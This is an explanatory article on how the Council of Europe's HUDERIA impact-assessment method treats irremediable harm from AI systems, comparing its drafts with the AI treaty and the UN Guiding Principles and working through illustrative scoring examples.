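# Irremediable harm in HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems

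## What is HUDERIA, and how is it tied to the Framework Convention on AI?

HUDERIA, short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment", is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system may affect these three things and deciding how to respond. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Using HUDERIA is voluntary for both governments and companies. A team using it assesses how bad each possible harm would be, how likely it is, and whether the people harmed could return to their previous situation. If they could not, the harm is irremediable.

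The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) drafted HUDERIA alongside a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". On its treaty page, the Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The Committee of Ministers, through which the member states' governments take the Council's decisions, adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty creates no new human rights. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), its purpose is to make states apply their existing obligations to AI systems, from design to retirement. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures to the same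 end. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

### The four elements

HUDERIA has two layers. The HUDERIA Methodology is the general document, with the concepts and the steps, and the HUDERIA Model is a set of supporting tools. The Methodology has four elements:

1. Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) gathers risk factors, maps possible impacts and ends in triage, where the team decides whether the system needs further assessment or should not be built or used at all.
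2. The stakeholder engagement process brings in people whom the system may affect, so that the team can check and fill out what it found on its own.
3. The risk and impact assessment examines each possible or actual harm in detail and rates it.
4. The mitigation plan sets out what the team will do about each harm, in a fixed order of preference (avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate), and how affected people can seek a remedy.

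Suppose a government agency wants a system that decides who is eligible for social benefits, which is one of the Council's own examples. In COBRA, the agency's team would record, among other things, whether past decisions in that field discriminated against some group, since the system may learn from them. Such past discrimination is a risk factor, meaning a condition associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. The team would then list the rights at stake and make a first estimate of how serious the harms are. If they looked serious, claimants could tell the team how a wrongly refused payment affects a household, and the team would then move on to the third and fourth elements. For a system with insignificant or unlikely impacts, the work can stop at triage.

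The team repeats the exercise as the system or its surroundings change. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the edition that prints both layers together, allows users to rearrange the elements or use only some of them.

### Severity and probability

Severity is how bad an impact would be. It has three components in HUDERIA:

- Scale, or gravity, is the seriousness of the harm to those who suffer it.
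- Scope is how many people the impact reaches and over what period. The COBRA tools illustrate the range with a chatbot at a local charity of 60 employees at one end and a state identity platform for more than 50 million people at the other.
- Reversibility, or remediability, is how far affected people can regain their situation before the impact or an equivalent one. Irremediable harm is its lowest degree.

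Probability is how likely the impact is to occur, and it is a separate variable from severity. A team estimates probability from whatever data, expert judgement and knowledge of the setting the team has. A small delay that is almost certain to happen is therefore still less severe than a wrongful imprisonment that is very unlikely.

### From proposal to publication

The method goes back to the CAI's predecessor, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which from 2019 to 2021 studied whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI's policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal, which the Institute produced in 2021. The CAI took over in 2022. It adopted the Methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025.

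The tools have come more slowly. A footnote in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the version that the CAI adopted, gave 2025 as the date for the Model. The CAI finished one part of it that year, the COBRA resources, which list risk factors, areas of concern and sensitive sectors. The CAI adopted them on 5 November 2025, the Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026, and the Council published them with the Methodology in April 2026. The resources are lettered A, B, C, E and F. The CAI considered a Resource D and left it out, but did not rule out adding it later.

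The rest fell to a successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which began work on 1 January 2026. Footnotes in the April edition promise two things from it within the year: resources for stakeholder engagement and a section on roles and responsibilities. CDNET's own list is longer. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee's first meeting, in April, dealt with five further components of the Model:

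| Component | Where it stood after the April 2026 meeting |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder engagement | Draft text under revision |
| Roles and responsibilities | Discussion paper, with a draft due for adoption at the next plenary |
| Procurement guidelines | Discussion paper, with a new working group |
| Interoperability clauses | New working group |
| Templates and workflow | Put off until the others had advanced |

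The next plenary was due on 21–23 October 2026. As far as the Council of Europe's public pages show, none of the five components has been published. The *HUDERIA* page offers only the Methodology and the COBRA resources, and CDNET's page lists the October meeting without results. Judging by their titles, none of the five is a tool for the risk and impact assessment, the element in which a team rates reversibility in full. Assessors have only a few paragraphs in the Methodology to guide that rating.

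### From planned annex to stand-alone guidance

HUDERIA has no legal force, though an early plan would have made it part of the treaty. The CAI's secretariat described the plan in the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (May 2022). The method would go into an appendix to the treaty, where it would be easier to revise. The treaty itself would require states to supervise how developers and users applied the method, and to train the people involved. COBRA would serve as a threshold test, and for systems that crossed the threshold, the core of the method would be "an obligation to address" a set of questions.

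A confidential Council of Europe draft, which the civil liberties group Statewatch has put online, followed this plan and placed the method in an annex. The draft is undated but probably later than the outline, since in it the secretariat describes the methodology as already prepared. Both documents would still have let states decide the details of stakeholder engagement. The draft's risk variables differed from those the CAI later adopted.

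The adopted Methodology dropped the annex and describes HUDERIA as optional, "stand-alone" guidance without legal effect. The CAI did not intend HUDERIA as an aid to interpreting the treaty. A state that has joined the treaty (a Party) may use all of HUDERIA, adapt parts of it or choose another method, so long as it meets the treaty's requirements. The disclaimer about interpretation matters most for irremediable harm, because HUDERIA's definition of "severity" does not settle what the word means in the treaty.

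The preface to the COBRA resources in the 2026 edition adds that HUDERIA has a "facilitative role" but is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". This is slightly at odds with the CAI's original brief. The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* page records that the CAI was to prepare a non-binding method to support the treaty's implementation. The two statements are compatible if "support" only means help. A state can draw on HUDERIA when it designs its own rules, but running a HUDERIA assessment does not by itself show that the state has done what the treaty requires. The preface also says the tools are not examples of best practice or minimum standards.

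The treaty's explanatory report contains traces of the older plan. Its commentary on risk management mentions developing a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria" and a "uniform approach" to identifying and evaluating risks. These are almost word for word the aims that the secretariat set for HUDERIA in 2022. The commentary does not name HUDERIA, however, and the next point it covers is the flexibility that states should have.

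### What the treaty requires on severity and probability

The treaty's rules on risk are in Article 16, the only article in Chapter V. It obliges each Party to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Existing laws can count as such measures. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists the requirements in the article's second paragraph. The measures must take due account of a system's context and intended use, and of the severity and probability of potential impacts. Where appropriate, they must consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake. They must also apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring, documentation and testing.

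Article 1(2) of the treaty also lets Parties grade their measures by the severity and probability of adverse impacts, so that low-risk uses need not face the same burdens as high-risk ones.

Neither article mentions reversibility. Paragraph 108 of the explanatory report lists it with severity, probability and duration as very important factors that "should be taken into account" in managing risk. The report thus treats reversibility as separate from severity, whereas HUDERIA makes it part of severity and places duration under scope. The CAI nonetheless names the Framework Convention, along with two United Nations sources, as the basis for its three-part definition of severity, a claim that the wording of Article 16 does little to support.

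The difference has some legal weight, because the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty and can only help readers understand it. A Party whose law required assessors to weigh severity and probability, without mentioning reversibility, could argue that it had met the letter of Article 16. Paragraph 108 would be the obvious reply, and a good one, but it is commentary and not part of the treaty's text.

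Article 16(4) covers uses of AI that no safeguard makes acceptable. It requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure where the Party itself considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report reserves bans and moratoria for unacceptable risks and recommends reviewing them, so that a state can lift one when the risk has fallen far enough. HUDERIA's triage raises a similar question about a single system, which the project team usually answers.

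### Who has signed and ratified

The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. Signing shows an intention to join, and ratification makes the signatory a Party. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in a copy dated 23 October 2026: the European Union and 20 states. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

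The treaty takes effect just over three months after it receives five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more had arrived the day after that copy was made, it could not have taken effect before February 2027. At CDNET's April meeting, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were working towards ratification.

The European Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states. Its 27 members all belong to the Council of Europe, but they are not joining the treaty separately. The Council of the European Union concluded in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the treaty overlaps so much with existing EU law that only the Union should become a Party. As things stand, the three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members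 outside the Union, 15 of which have signed.

Under the same decision, the EU, which is the only Party so far, will apply the treaty internally "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. HUDERIA allows for this, since one of its stated aims is compatibility with the Act's risk management and fundamental rights assessments.

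## How does HUDERIA judge whether a harm can be undone?

A team that uses HUDERIA rates reversibility twice, first roughly in COBRA and then in detail in the risk and impact assessment. Both times, the team asks whether the people affected can be returned to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and the same harm can be more reversible for one person than for another.

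### The first estimate

The team first rates reversibility in COBRA's third step, the mapping of impacts. For each impact, it estimates scale, scope, reversibility and probability for every group that the impact could reach. A benefits agency would therefore rate an impact separately for claimants with savings and claimants without. If national law or policy defines these variables more precisely, the team can use those definitions.

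In the order that the CAI suggests, the team makes this estimate before the stakeholder engagement process, so it may not yet have heard from anyone the system could harm. The Alan Turing Institute's original proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), left remediability out of the first-stage score and moved it to the later assessment, where affected people take part and the team knows the context of each harm. An early estimate of reversibility may well be poor, but without one a team could decide how closely to examine a system before asking whether its harms are permanent.

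### The closer look

If the first estimate points to serious impacts, the team reconsiders reversibility in the risk and impact assessment. It works out how each harm could happen and then rates the four variables properly. According to the Council of Europe's 2026 edition, judging reversibility requires knowledge of the specific context and the people harmed. The team also considers how much effort it would take to reverse the harm, which can vary with people's age, their position in society and the circumstances of the harm. Vulnerable and marginalised groups are often less resilient.

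Suppose the benefits agency's system wrongly stops two households' payments for three months, and the agency then pays the arrears. A household with savings is back where it was, but one without savings may have lost its flat in the second month, and the arrears will not bring back the flat or the children's places at the local school. The harm is therefore reversible for the first household and at best partly reversible for the second, even though the error and the repayment were the same.

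The CAI's wording combines how much of their earlier situation people can regain with how hard it is to regain it, although a harm can be serious in one respect and minor in the other. For example, if the state wrongly strips someone of citizenship, they may recover it in full, but only after six years in court. A person whom a chatbot falsely links to a crime may get a correction within a day but permanently lose the trust of a few neighbours. The Methodology has no rule for ranking these cases, so two careful teams could rank them in opposite orders.

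"Equivalent" also needs interpreting. A worker whom a faulty screening tool kept out of one job may find a comparable one, which most people would call equivalent. Repaying lost money with interest also restores the person. But a payment for a lost eye is compensation, which the CAI's mitigation plan treats separately from restoration, so the prospect of a payout does not make a harm reversible.

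According to the CAI's guidance on mitigation, delay in dealing with a harm may also make it harder to reverse. The household without savings could have kept its flat if the agency had caught the error in the first month. A rating made before launch therefore depends partly on a guess about how soon somebody will notice a mistake.

The Methodology gives teams numbered questions on scale and scope but none on reversibility. Leslie and colleagues had drafted two. One asked how remediable each impact was and referred assessors to a "Remediability Table" of categories. The other asked whether some groups were more exposed to harm that is irreversible or difficult to overcome. That question became the remark about resilience in the adopted text, which omits the table.

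### How reversibility differs from scale and duration

The scale of a harm does not determine whether it can be undone. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, the injury is serious but usually heals with treatment. A photo app that deletes someone's only pictures of a holiday causes a small loss that nobody can undo.

The 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues mixed scale with reversibility. The top level in its table of gravity levels included "irreversible injury" to a person's physical, psychological or moral integrity. The next level down covered "enduring" degradation, and the one below that "temporary" degradation. A team that used the table and then rated remediability would have counted permanence twice. The adopted Methodology has no such table, so it separates the two variables more clearly, but a team that defines its own gravity levels could easily mix them again.

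How long a harm lasts, which HUDERIA counts under scope, is also separate from whether it can be undone. If a pension office's software slightly underpays a retired teacher for eight years, the office can still work out the arrears and pay them with interest. But if a faulty identity check turns a voter away on election day, the exclusion lasts only a few hours, and nobody can give that person a vote in that election once the polls have closed.

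Permanent harm raises the ratings for both scope and reversibility. One of the Council's examples is an AI system that controls the movements of a surgical robot. If the robot blinded a patient, the team would record a lifelong time frame under scope and no prospect of restoration under reversibility. The CAI neither rules out nor warns against counting permanence in both ratings. The overlap matters little in a written assessment, because the team is answering two separate questions, but it matters more when a team turns the answers into numbers and adds them up.

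Vulnerability counts in all three components of severity. Under scale, the team asks who would suffer the harm most acutely. Under scope, it considers protected characteristics and how large a share of a vulnerable group the harm would reach. Under reversibility, it considers resilience. The same fact about a group, such as poverty, can therefore raise all three. That seems right where poverty does make a harm worse, more widespread and harder to escape, but the team needs to check each effect separately.

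### What the COBRA resources add

The introduction to the COBRA resources describes them as help with risk factors that affect the scope, scale, probability and reversibility of a harm. The overview on the same page mentions only probability. Most of the entries concern only probability, but a few bear on whether a harm can be undone.

Entry A.3.3 asks for the widest time scale on which a system could affect people, including effects that outlast its use. The Council of Europe gives three examples:

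- The short-term one is a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears, eviction notices and complaints for a municipal housing office.
- The medium-term one is a system that predicts which pupils will fail at school and can lead to their redirection to vocational tracks.
- The long-term one is a classifier that a national migration agency uses to sort immigration, long-term visa and citizenship applications into low, medium and high risk.

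These labels don't reliably indicate whether a harm can be undone. The chatbot is the short-term example, but a tenant who misses the deadline for contesting an eviction because it gave the wrong date may lose their home permanently. A wrong rating from the migration agency's classifier may do no lasting harm if an officer corrects it the next morning.

Entry A.4.3 covers whether children are likely to use the system or be affected by it. The CAI warns that impacts on children can be disproportionate and long-lasting, because children are still developing, depend on adults and have little power. They are also less able to give informed consent or seek redress. Difficulty seeking redress affects whether a harm can be undone, since many repairs begin with a complaint. Age also matters because a school can return a wrongly redirected pupil to the academic track after three years, but by then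 the pupil's classmates will have advanced.

The only listed risk factor that mentions reversibility is B.6.2, on systems whose outputs are hard to explain, predict or verify. The CAI notes that the risks grow when "no safeguards exist to ensure reversibility or human intervention". Reversibility here seems to mean being able to reverse what the system has done, for example by letting an official cancel its decision. That is a useful safeguard, but cancelling a decision doesn't always undo the harm it caused. In the earlier example, the benefits agency reversed its decision for both households but restored only one of them to its previous position.

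The resources contain no scale of reversibility and no list of irremediable harms. The closest thing is Resource F, which lists sectors and the issues that arise in them. Under healthcare it includes life-sustaining treatment and end-of-life decisions, under policing the use of lethal force, and under migration expulsion, extradition and deportation. An experienced assessor would look for irremediable harm in all of these, but the CAI did not mark them as areas where it might occur. A short list of harms that nobody can reverse, such as death, would have given teams a firm starting point. There is a fair argument against adding other harms to a fixed list, because so much depends on the person and the setting.

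### An illustration: the migration agency's classifier

The Council describes the migration agency's classifier in a single sentence. The harms and ratings that follow are an illustration based on that sentence, not part of HUDERIA.

Suppose the agency trained the classifier on its own past decisions, which were unfairly harsh on applicants from one country. Officers usually refuse applications that the system rates as high risk, and the agency can remove refused applicants who have no other right to stay. Medium-risk applications go into a queue for extra checks. The team is assessing two possible harms. The first is that the agency wrongly removes someone to a country where the authorities persecute them. The second is that many applicants wait a year longer than they should.

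| Variable | Wrongful removal | Long delays |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Extreme: imprisonment, torture or death | Low to moderate for most: uncertainty, lost job offers, time away from family |
| Scope | A few people, possibly for life | Thousands of people, for about a year |
| Reversibility | Very low, and nil if the person dies | High for most, low for some |
| Probability | Low if officers check each case and appeals suspend removal, otherwise higher | High |

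On a first estimate, the team might rate the removal as partly reversible, since the agency can withdraw its refusal and let the person return. In the closer look, refugee lawyers could explain what tends to happen on arrival. The police may take the person's passport at the airport, and the agency has no power to get it back. If the person is still free and can travel, a quick return may restore almost everything. Someone who has been tortured regains the right to live in the country by returning but may not recover their health, and if the person has died, the harm cannot be undone.

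The reversibility rating depends on which outcome the team has in mind. Leslie and colleagues told assessors to assume the worst case when rating gravity, but the adopted Methodology has no such instruction for reversibility. A team could reasonably write "low" if it rated a typical outcome but would have to write "irremediable" if it rated the worst one.

The delays look easier to undo. The agency can approve the applications, backdate people's residence rights and refund their fees, and most applicants will be roughly where they would have been. Some will not, such as an applicant whose mother died abroad while the applicant could not travel, or a two-year-old who spent the year apart from a parent. The group-by-group estimate in COBRA matters because the high rating for the majority will hide these cases if the team treats all applicants as one group.

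### Can an institution be restored?

HUDERIA's definition of reversibility fits democracy and the rule of law less well. The CAI wrote it in terms of affected persons and did not mention courts, parliaments or elections. Teams must still consider reversibility for each area of concern, and democracy and the rule of law are two of the 17 areas in the COBRA resources.

The focus on persons goes back to the 2021 proposal, whose template repeated the remediability question under both headings, each time about the effect on rights-holders. But in its guidance on combining the variables, the CAI suggests that, for democracy and the rule of law, teams may take account of wide and "long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society in general". The version that the Council of Europe published in 2024 put slightly more stress on such effects, with the words "in particular". However, "long-lasting"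 describes duration, so it belongs to scope. The scope section's question about time scale refers expressly to democracy and the rule of law, and the reversibility section has no matching reference.

The rating can depend on whether the team considers only the people harmed or also the institution. Resource F lists the assignment of cases to judges as a sensitive use of AI. Suppose that for two years a court's software steers lawsuits against the government towards judges who favour it. Much of the harm to the litigants is reversible, because they can have new hearings. The damage to the court is harder to reverse. The court can replace the software in a day, but it cannot make the public trust it again, and the COBRA resources list loss of public confidence in the justice system as a risk.

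A team could record the lost trust under scope, as an effect that lasts for years. That would show how long the damage might last, but not whether anyone could repair it. To rate reversibility, the team would have to extend the definition to cover institutions, which HUDERIA's flexibility allows. It would then have to define the court's earlier situation. If many people already distrusted the court before the software was introduced, a return to that level of trust would count as reversing the harm, even though many people would still distrust the court.

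## Does HUDERIA give irremediable harm the most weight?

HUDERIA does not give irremediable harm the most weight. The CAI lists scale, scope, reversibility and probability as variables that a team may use to rate each harm, but it does not rank them. Reversibility is third in the list in the Council of Europe's 2026 edition and last in the summary on its website, but nothing suggests that either order matters. HUDERIA's guidance on mitigation gives some support to the idea that irremediable harms should take priority, and the United Nations documents that the CAI cites for its idea of severity give more.

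### Who sets the weights

After listing the variables, the CAI suggests that users consider a method for combining them into a level of risk. The method could be a numerical formula, a risk matrix (a grid that gives a risk level for each pairing of values, such as severity and probability) or a set of rules in words. The final choice is up to the authorities or, where applicable, the project team responsible for the system. The first published version (Council of Europe, 2024) has the same list and suggestion and leaves the same freedom to choose a method, so the 2026 edition did not drop an earlier ranking of the variables.

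A team could therefore decide that any irremediable harm gets the top rating, whatever its scale. It could also treat reversibility as one of four equal inputs, or give it very little weight. All three approaches are consistent with HUDERIA, as long as the team considers reversibility for each harm and each affected group. A government that wanted all its agencies to weigh reversibility the same way could set a rule in law or policy.

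The CAI's few hints about combining the variables concern scale and scope. For human rights, it suggests that a method may take account of grave harms that reach few people and slight harms that reach many. For democracy and the rule of law, it mentions wide and long-lasting effects. It doesn't mention reversibility in either case. In the guidance on the risk and impact assessment, the CAI notes that a team's answers about scale will matter when the team later decides which harms to deal with first. It says something similar about probability but not about reversibility. The hints are optional and the remarks are made in passing, so they don't show that the CAI thought reversibility less important. But they make it hard to argue that the CAI took for granted that irremediable harm has priority.

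### Harms that delay makes permanent

The CAI comes closest to prioritizing irremediable harm when it discusses the mitigation plan. A team that cannot deal with every harm at once has to choose an order. The CAI says this may be necessary, for example, when a harm could become less reversible because of delay or because the person or group affected is especially vulnerable.

In HUDERIA, the threat of irremediable harm is a reason to set priorities, but it doesn't determine what they are. The sentence that mentions this threat also says that the relative probability and severity of the harms should guide the decision. Reversibility is part of severity, but the team weighs it together with everything else, so irremediable harms don't automatically come first.

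Suppose the benefits agency discovers two faults at the same time. One has underpaid 40,000 pensioners by a few euros a month, which the agency can repay at any time. The other has stopped payments to 30 households, whose landlords will evict them in two weeks. Most teams would help the 30 households first, and HUDERIA supports that choice, since losing a home is graver than losing a few euros and harder to undo. But a team whose method gave most weight to the number of people affected could start with the pensioners without breaking any rule in the Methodology.

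### The mitigation hierarchy

The mitigation plan's order of preference, which the CAI calls the mitigation hierarchy, is optional. Its four levels, from most to least preferred, are:

1. **Avoid.** The team changes the system, or the way people develop or deploy it, at the outset so that the harm does not happen.
2. **Mitigate.** The team makes changes that keep the harm as small as possible.
3. **Restore.** The team returns the affected people to a situation similar or equivalent to their earlier one.
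4. **Compensate.** The team makes up for the harm in kind or by other means, where this is feasible and the other approaches are neither possible nor effective.

Before launch, no harm has happened yet, so the first two levels matter most. Once the system is in use, all four can apply, sometimes at the same time.

The migration agency in the earlier illustration could avoid wrongful removals caused by its classifier by not using it in any decision that can lead to removal. It could mitigate the risk by having an officer check every high-risk rating and by suspending removals during appeals. If it still removed someone wrongly, it could try to restore that person's position by bringing them back and reinstating their right to stay. If the person had died, it could only pay the family compensation.

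The CAI does not discuss irremediable harm in connection with the hierarchy, but its definitions imply that restoration, the third level, is unavailable when a harm is irremediable. A team that fails to avoid or mitigate such a harm can only compensate for it, which is a poor last resort. This is a good reason to put more effort into preventing irremediable harms than reversible ones. The reason is weaker for partly reversible harms, because restoration can still repair some of the damage.

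However, the hierarchy does not rank harms against each other. It favours avoidance equally for a wrongly charged fee and a death, so a team that can prevent only one of two harms needs another rule to choose between them.

The CAI tells teams that, in all situations, choices that avoid or mitigate harm "should be preferred" to choices that compensate people for it. A company that planned to accept a few permanent injuries and set money aside for the claims would go against this guidance.

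If avoidance and mitigation both look inadequate, the team can reconsider whether to build or use the system. For this, the CAI suggests returning to the "zero questions" from triage, which help a team decide whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. They cover, among other things, whether existing tools would do the job better, whether the data are good enough and whether the team has the resources to mitigate the risks, but none of them mentions reversibility.

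### The UN Guiding Principles

The stronger claim, that irremediable harms come first, is easier to trace to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, developed these 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are not legally binding.

Principle 14 applies the responsibility to respect human rights to companies of every size, but allows their policies and processes to differ, partly according to how severe their impacts are. The official commentary adds that small companies can also cause severe harm and then need measures to match. It lists the criteria for severity as "scale, scope and irremediable character", in that order and without weights.

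Under Principle 24, companies that have to set priorities should first try to prevent and mitigate the impacts "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The word "or" makes the threat of irremediability a separate ground for acting first. In the example of the two faults, a company following Principle 24 would have a clear reason to start with the 30 households, since waiting would make their harm permanent but not the pensioners' losses. The CAI's sentence about delay resembles Principle 24, but it gives lost reversibility only as an example of when to set priorities, and it includes probability as a factor in deciding them.

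Even so, Principle 24 does not put irremediable harm above everything else. Severity and the risk that delay will make harm irremediable are both grounds for acting first, and the principle does not rank them. The commentary leans towards severity, since companies should begin with the most severe impacts while recognising that delay may affect whether harm can be remedied.

The second ground, which concerns delay, also gives no priority to harm that is already beyond repair. Suppose a company's scheduling software contributed to a fatal accident last month, and an error in its payroll system is about to cost several foreign workers their visas. The company must urgently prevent another death because death is so severe. The second ground applies to the payroll error, since quick action may still save the visas, but not to the death that has already happened.

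The UN human rights office worked with Ruggie to write *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide to the principles. The guide answers several questions that the principles leave open, but does not add to the principles themselves.

According to the guide, a harm needs to be bad in only one of the three respects to count as severe. Irremediability can therefore make a harm severe on its own, but so can great scale or scope. Not every permanent loss is severe, though. The guide says that a harm with one of the characteristics can "reasonably" count as severe, and severity is relative to the other harms that the company has found. Few people would call the loss of the holiday photographs in the earlier example severe.

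According to the guide, the greater the scale or scope of a harm, the harder it often is to remedy. When a harm's scale, scope and difficulty of remedy rise together, it makes little difference which of them a company puts first. The order matters when they don't, such as when a company has to decide whether to first address a permanent harm to one person or a repairable harm to a million.

The guide goes further than HUDERIA on probability. It calls severity the "predominant factor" in human rights risk, and a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe potential harm less priority. The guide also calls remediability (whether people could still recover) "a key factor" in whether a company may legitimately put off dealing with such a harm. This is the strongest support for the claim in either UN document, because it gives remediability a role that scale and scope do not have. In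 the guide's example, workers whom a company has unfairly dismissed may have to move away to find other jobs if the company takes too long to respond, which makes reinstating them harder.

Together, the UN documents make irremediability one possible ground for calling a harm severe and a separate reason to act quickly, but they do not rank it above scale and scope. In these documents, priority determines only the order in which a company deals with harms, so once it has dealt with the most severe, it should move on to the next.

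HUDERIA takes even less from the Guiding Principles, since the CAI cites them only for what severity consists of. Principles 14 and 24 are also addressed to companies, while many of HUDERIA's users will be public authorities. A company that has committed to the Guiding Principles can still apply Principle 24 when it uses HUDERIA, because the CAI left the choice of method open. A public agency could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

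### What changed between the drafts

The CAI's silence on weights was a change from the original proposal, in which Leslie and colleagues supplied a complete formula for the first stage. It gave each potential harm a "risk index number":

Risk index number = severity + likelihood

Severity = gravity + number of people affected

The scores were as follows:

| Component | Possible scores |
|---|---|
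| Gravity | 1 (moderate or minor), 2 (serious), 3 (critical), 4 (catastrophic) |
| Number of people affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000), 1 (up to 100,000), 1.5 (up to 1 million), 2 (more than 1 million) |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely), 2 (possible), 3 (likely), 4 (very likely) |

The index ran from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the proposal's sample report, a possible threat to life or to physical, psychological or moral integrity scored 4 for gravity, 1 for the number of people and 2 for likelihood, a total of 7, which made it high risk. The bands did not entirely match the explanation around them. The proposal describes a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the formula gives it 5.5, which is moderate.

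Leslie and colleagues added the scores for severity and likelihood, which risk analysts commonly multiply, because they took the steps on their scales to be roughly logarithmic. On such a scale, each step up multiplies the underlying quantity, so adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities. They let severity contribute up to 6 of the 10 points because the UN guide calls it the predominant factor. Within severity, gravity could count for twice as much as the number of people affected, which they saw as crucial but supplementary. They also wanted to err on the side of caution in borderline cases.

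The index helped determine how much work would follow. A high or very high score called for full risk management and extensive involvement of the people affected. If the score was 8 or above, experts and stakeholders were also to examine whether anyone could reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

The proposal left remediability to the later assessment and gave it no score of its own in this formula, although permanence already counted towards gravity. Remediability also affected the first stage through the questionnaire, where some answers counted as "prohibitive" risk factors and called for pre-emptive measures. The proposal considered such measures appropriate where the severity, scale and "irremediableness" of a harm outweighed what risk reduction could achieve.

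In the later assessment, the proposal followed the UN documents closely. Leslie and colleagues quoted Principle 24 in full, including the words about delay, and wanted teams to set priorities by severity and either leave out probability or consider it only afterwards. The proposal therefore gave more priority to harms that might become irremediable than the adopted Methodology does, even though the proposal's formula had no separate term for remediability.

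The confidential Council of Europe draft that Statewatch put online kept the two stages but dropped the formula, letting each Party choose its own. Its first-stage variables were scale, scope and likelihood. The secretariat said these terms came from the UN Guiding Principles and an international engineering standard, although the Guiding Principles also list irremediable character. The draft introduced remediability only in the impact assessment, and then required the mitigation plan to record it.

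| | 2021 proposal | Leaked draft | Adopted Methodology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage variables | Gravity, number of people, likelihood | Scale, scope, likelihood | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability |
| Method of combining them | Fixed formula | Left to each Party | Left to authorities or project teams |
| When teams rate reversibility | Later stage | Later stage | Both stages |
| Basis for priorities | Severity, or delay that would make a harm irremediable | No set order, but teams must address every harm | Severity and probability |

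In both earlier texts, two harms with the same scale, scope and likelihood could get the same first rating even if people could recover from only one of them. The CAI corrected this by moving reversibility into COBRA. Before triage, a team is now more likely to notice a permanent harm that looks small and unlikely, but it still decides how much weight to give permanence.

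## When could the method underrate an irremediable harm?

A team can follow HUDERIA carefully and still rank an irremediable harm below one that people can recover from. This can happen when the team combines its ratings into a score, or at triage, before anyone has studied the harm closely.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

The migration agency's two possible harms, wrongful removal and long delays, show how much the rule matters. The scores below are illustrative, since HUDERIA has no scoring scheme. Each variable runs from 1 to 4. The third is irreversibility rather than reversibility, so a higher number is always worse.

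| Variable | Wrongful removal | Long delays |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 4 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 4 |
| Irreversibility | 4 | 1 |
| Probability | 1 | 4 |

HUDERIA permits all of the following rules, and they disagree about which harm comes first:

| Rule | Wrongful removal | Long delays | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four scores | 10 | 11 | Delays |
| Multiply all four scores | 16 | 32 | Delays |
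| Add the three severity scores, double the total, add probability | 19 | 18 | Removal |
| Compare irreversibility before anything else | 4 | 1 | Removal |

Each harm has two scores of 4, which cancel out when the team adds or multiplies. The delays then rank first only because they score 2 for scale, while the other remaining scores are all 1. The third rule reverses the order because it doubles the removal's lead on severity from two points to four, which exceeds the delays' three-point lead on probability.

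The two harms' scores are close. If the team raised the probability of wrongful removal from 1 to 2, perhaps because officers rarely overrule the classifier, the harms would tie whether the scores were added or multiplied. They would also tie if the team gave the removal a 2 for scope because its effects can last for life.

Some rules that sound protective have the same weakness. A team might apply the UN guide's point that one bad feature can make a harm severe, and set severity at the highest of the three component scores. Both harms would then score 4 for severity, and the delays would rank first because they are more probable.

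Part of the problem is that these scores are only ranks. A 4 for scale is worse than a 2, but that doesn't make torture exactly twice as bad as a year of uncertainty. A team could avoid the arithmetic by using a rule stated in words, such as putting any harm that scores 4 for both scale and irreversibility in the top group, however unlikely it is. Wrongful removal would qualify, but the lost holiday photographs from the earlier example would not. A rule based only on irreversibility would rank those photographs above a year's delay for thousands of people.

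### How an unlikely harm can drop out at triage

Triage spares low-risk systems a burdensome assessment. Under the Council of Europe's 2026 edition, the team can stop after triage if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". Serious potential impacts may justify further work.

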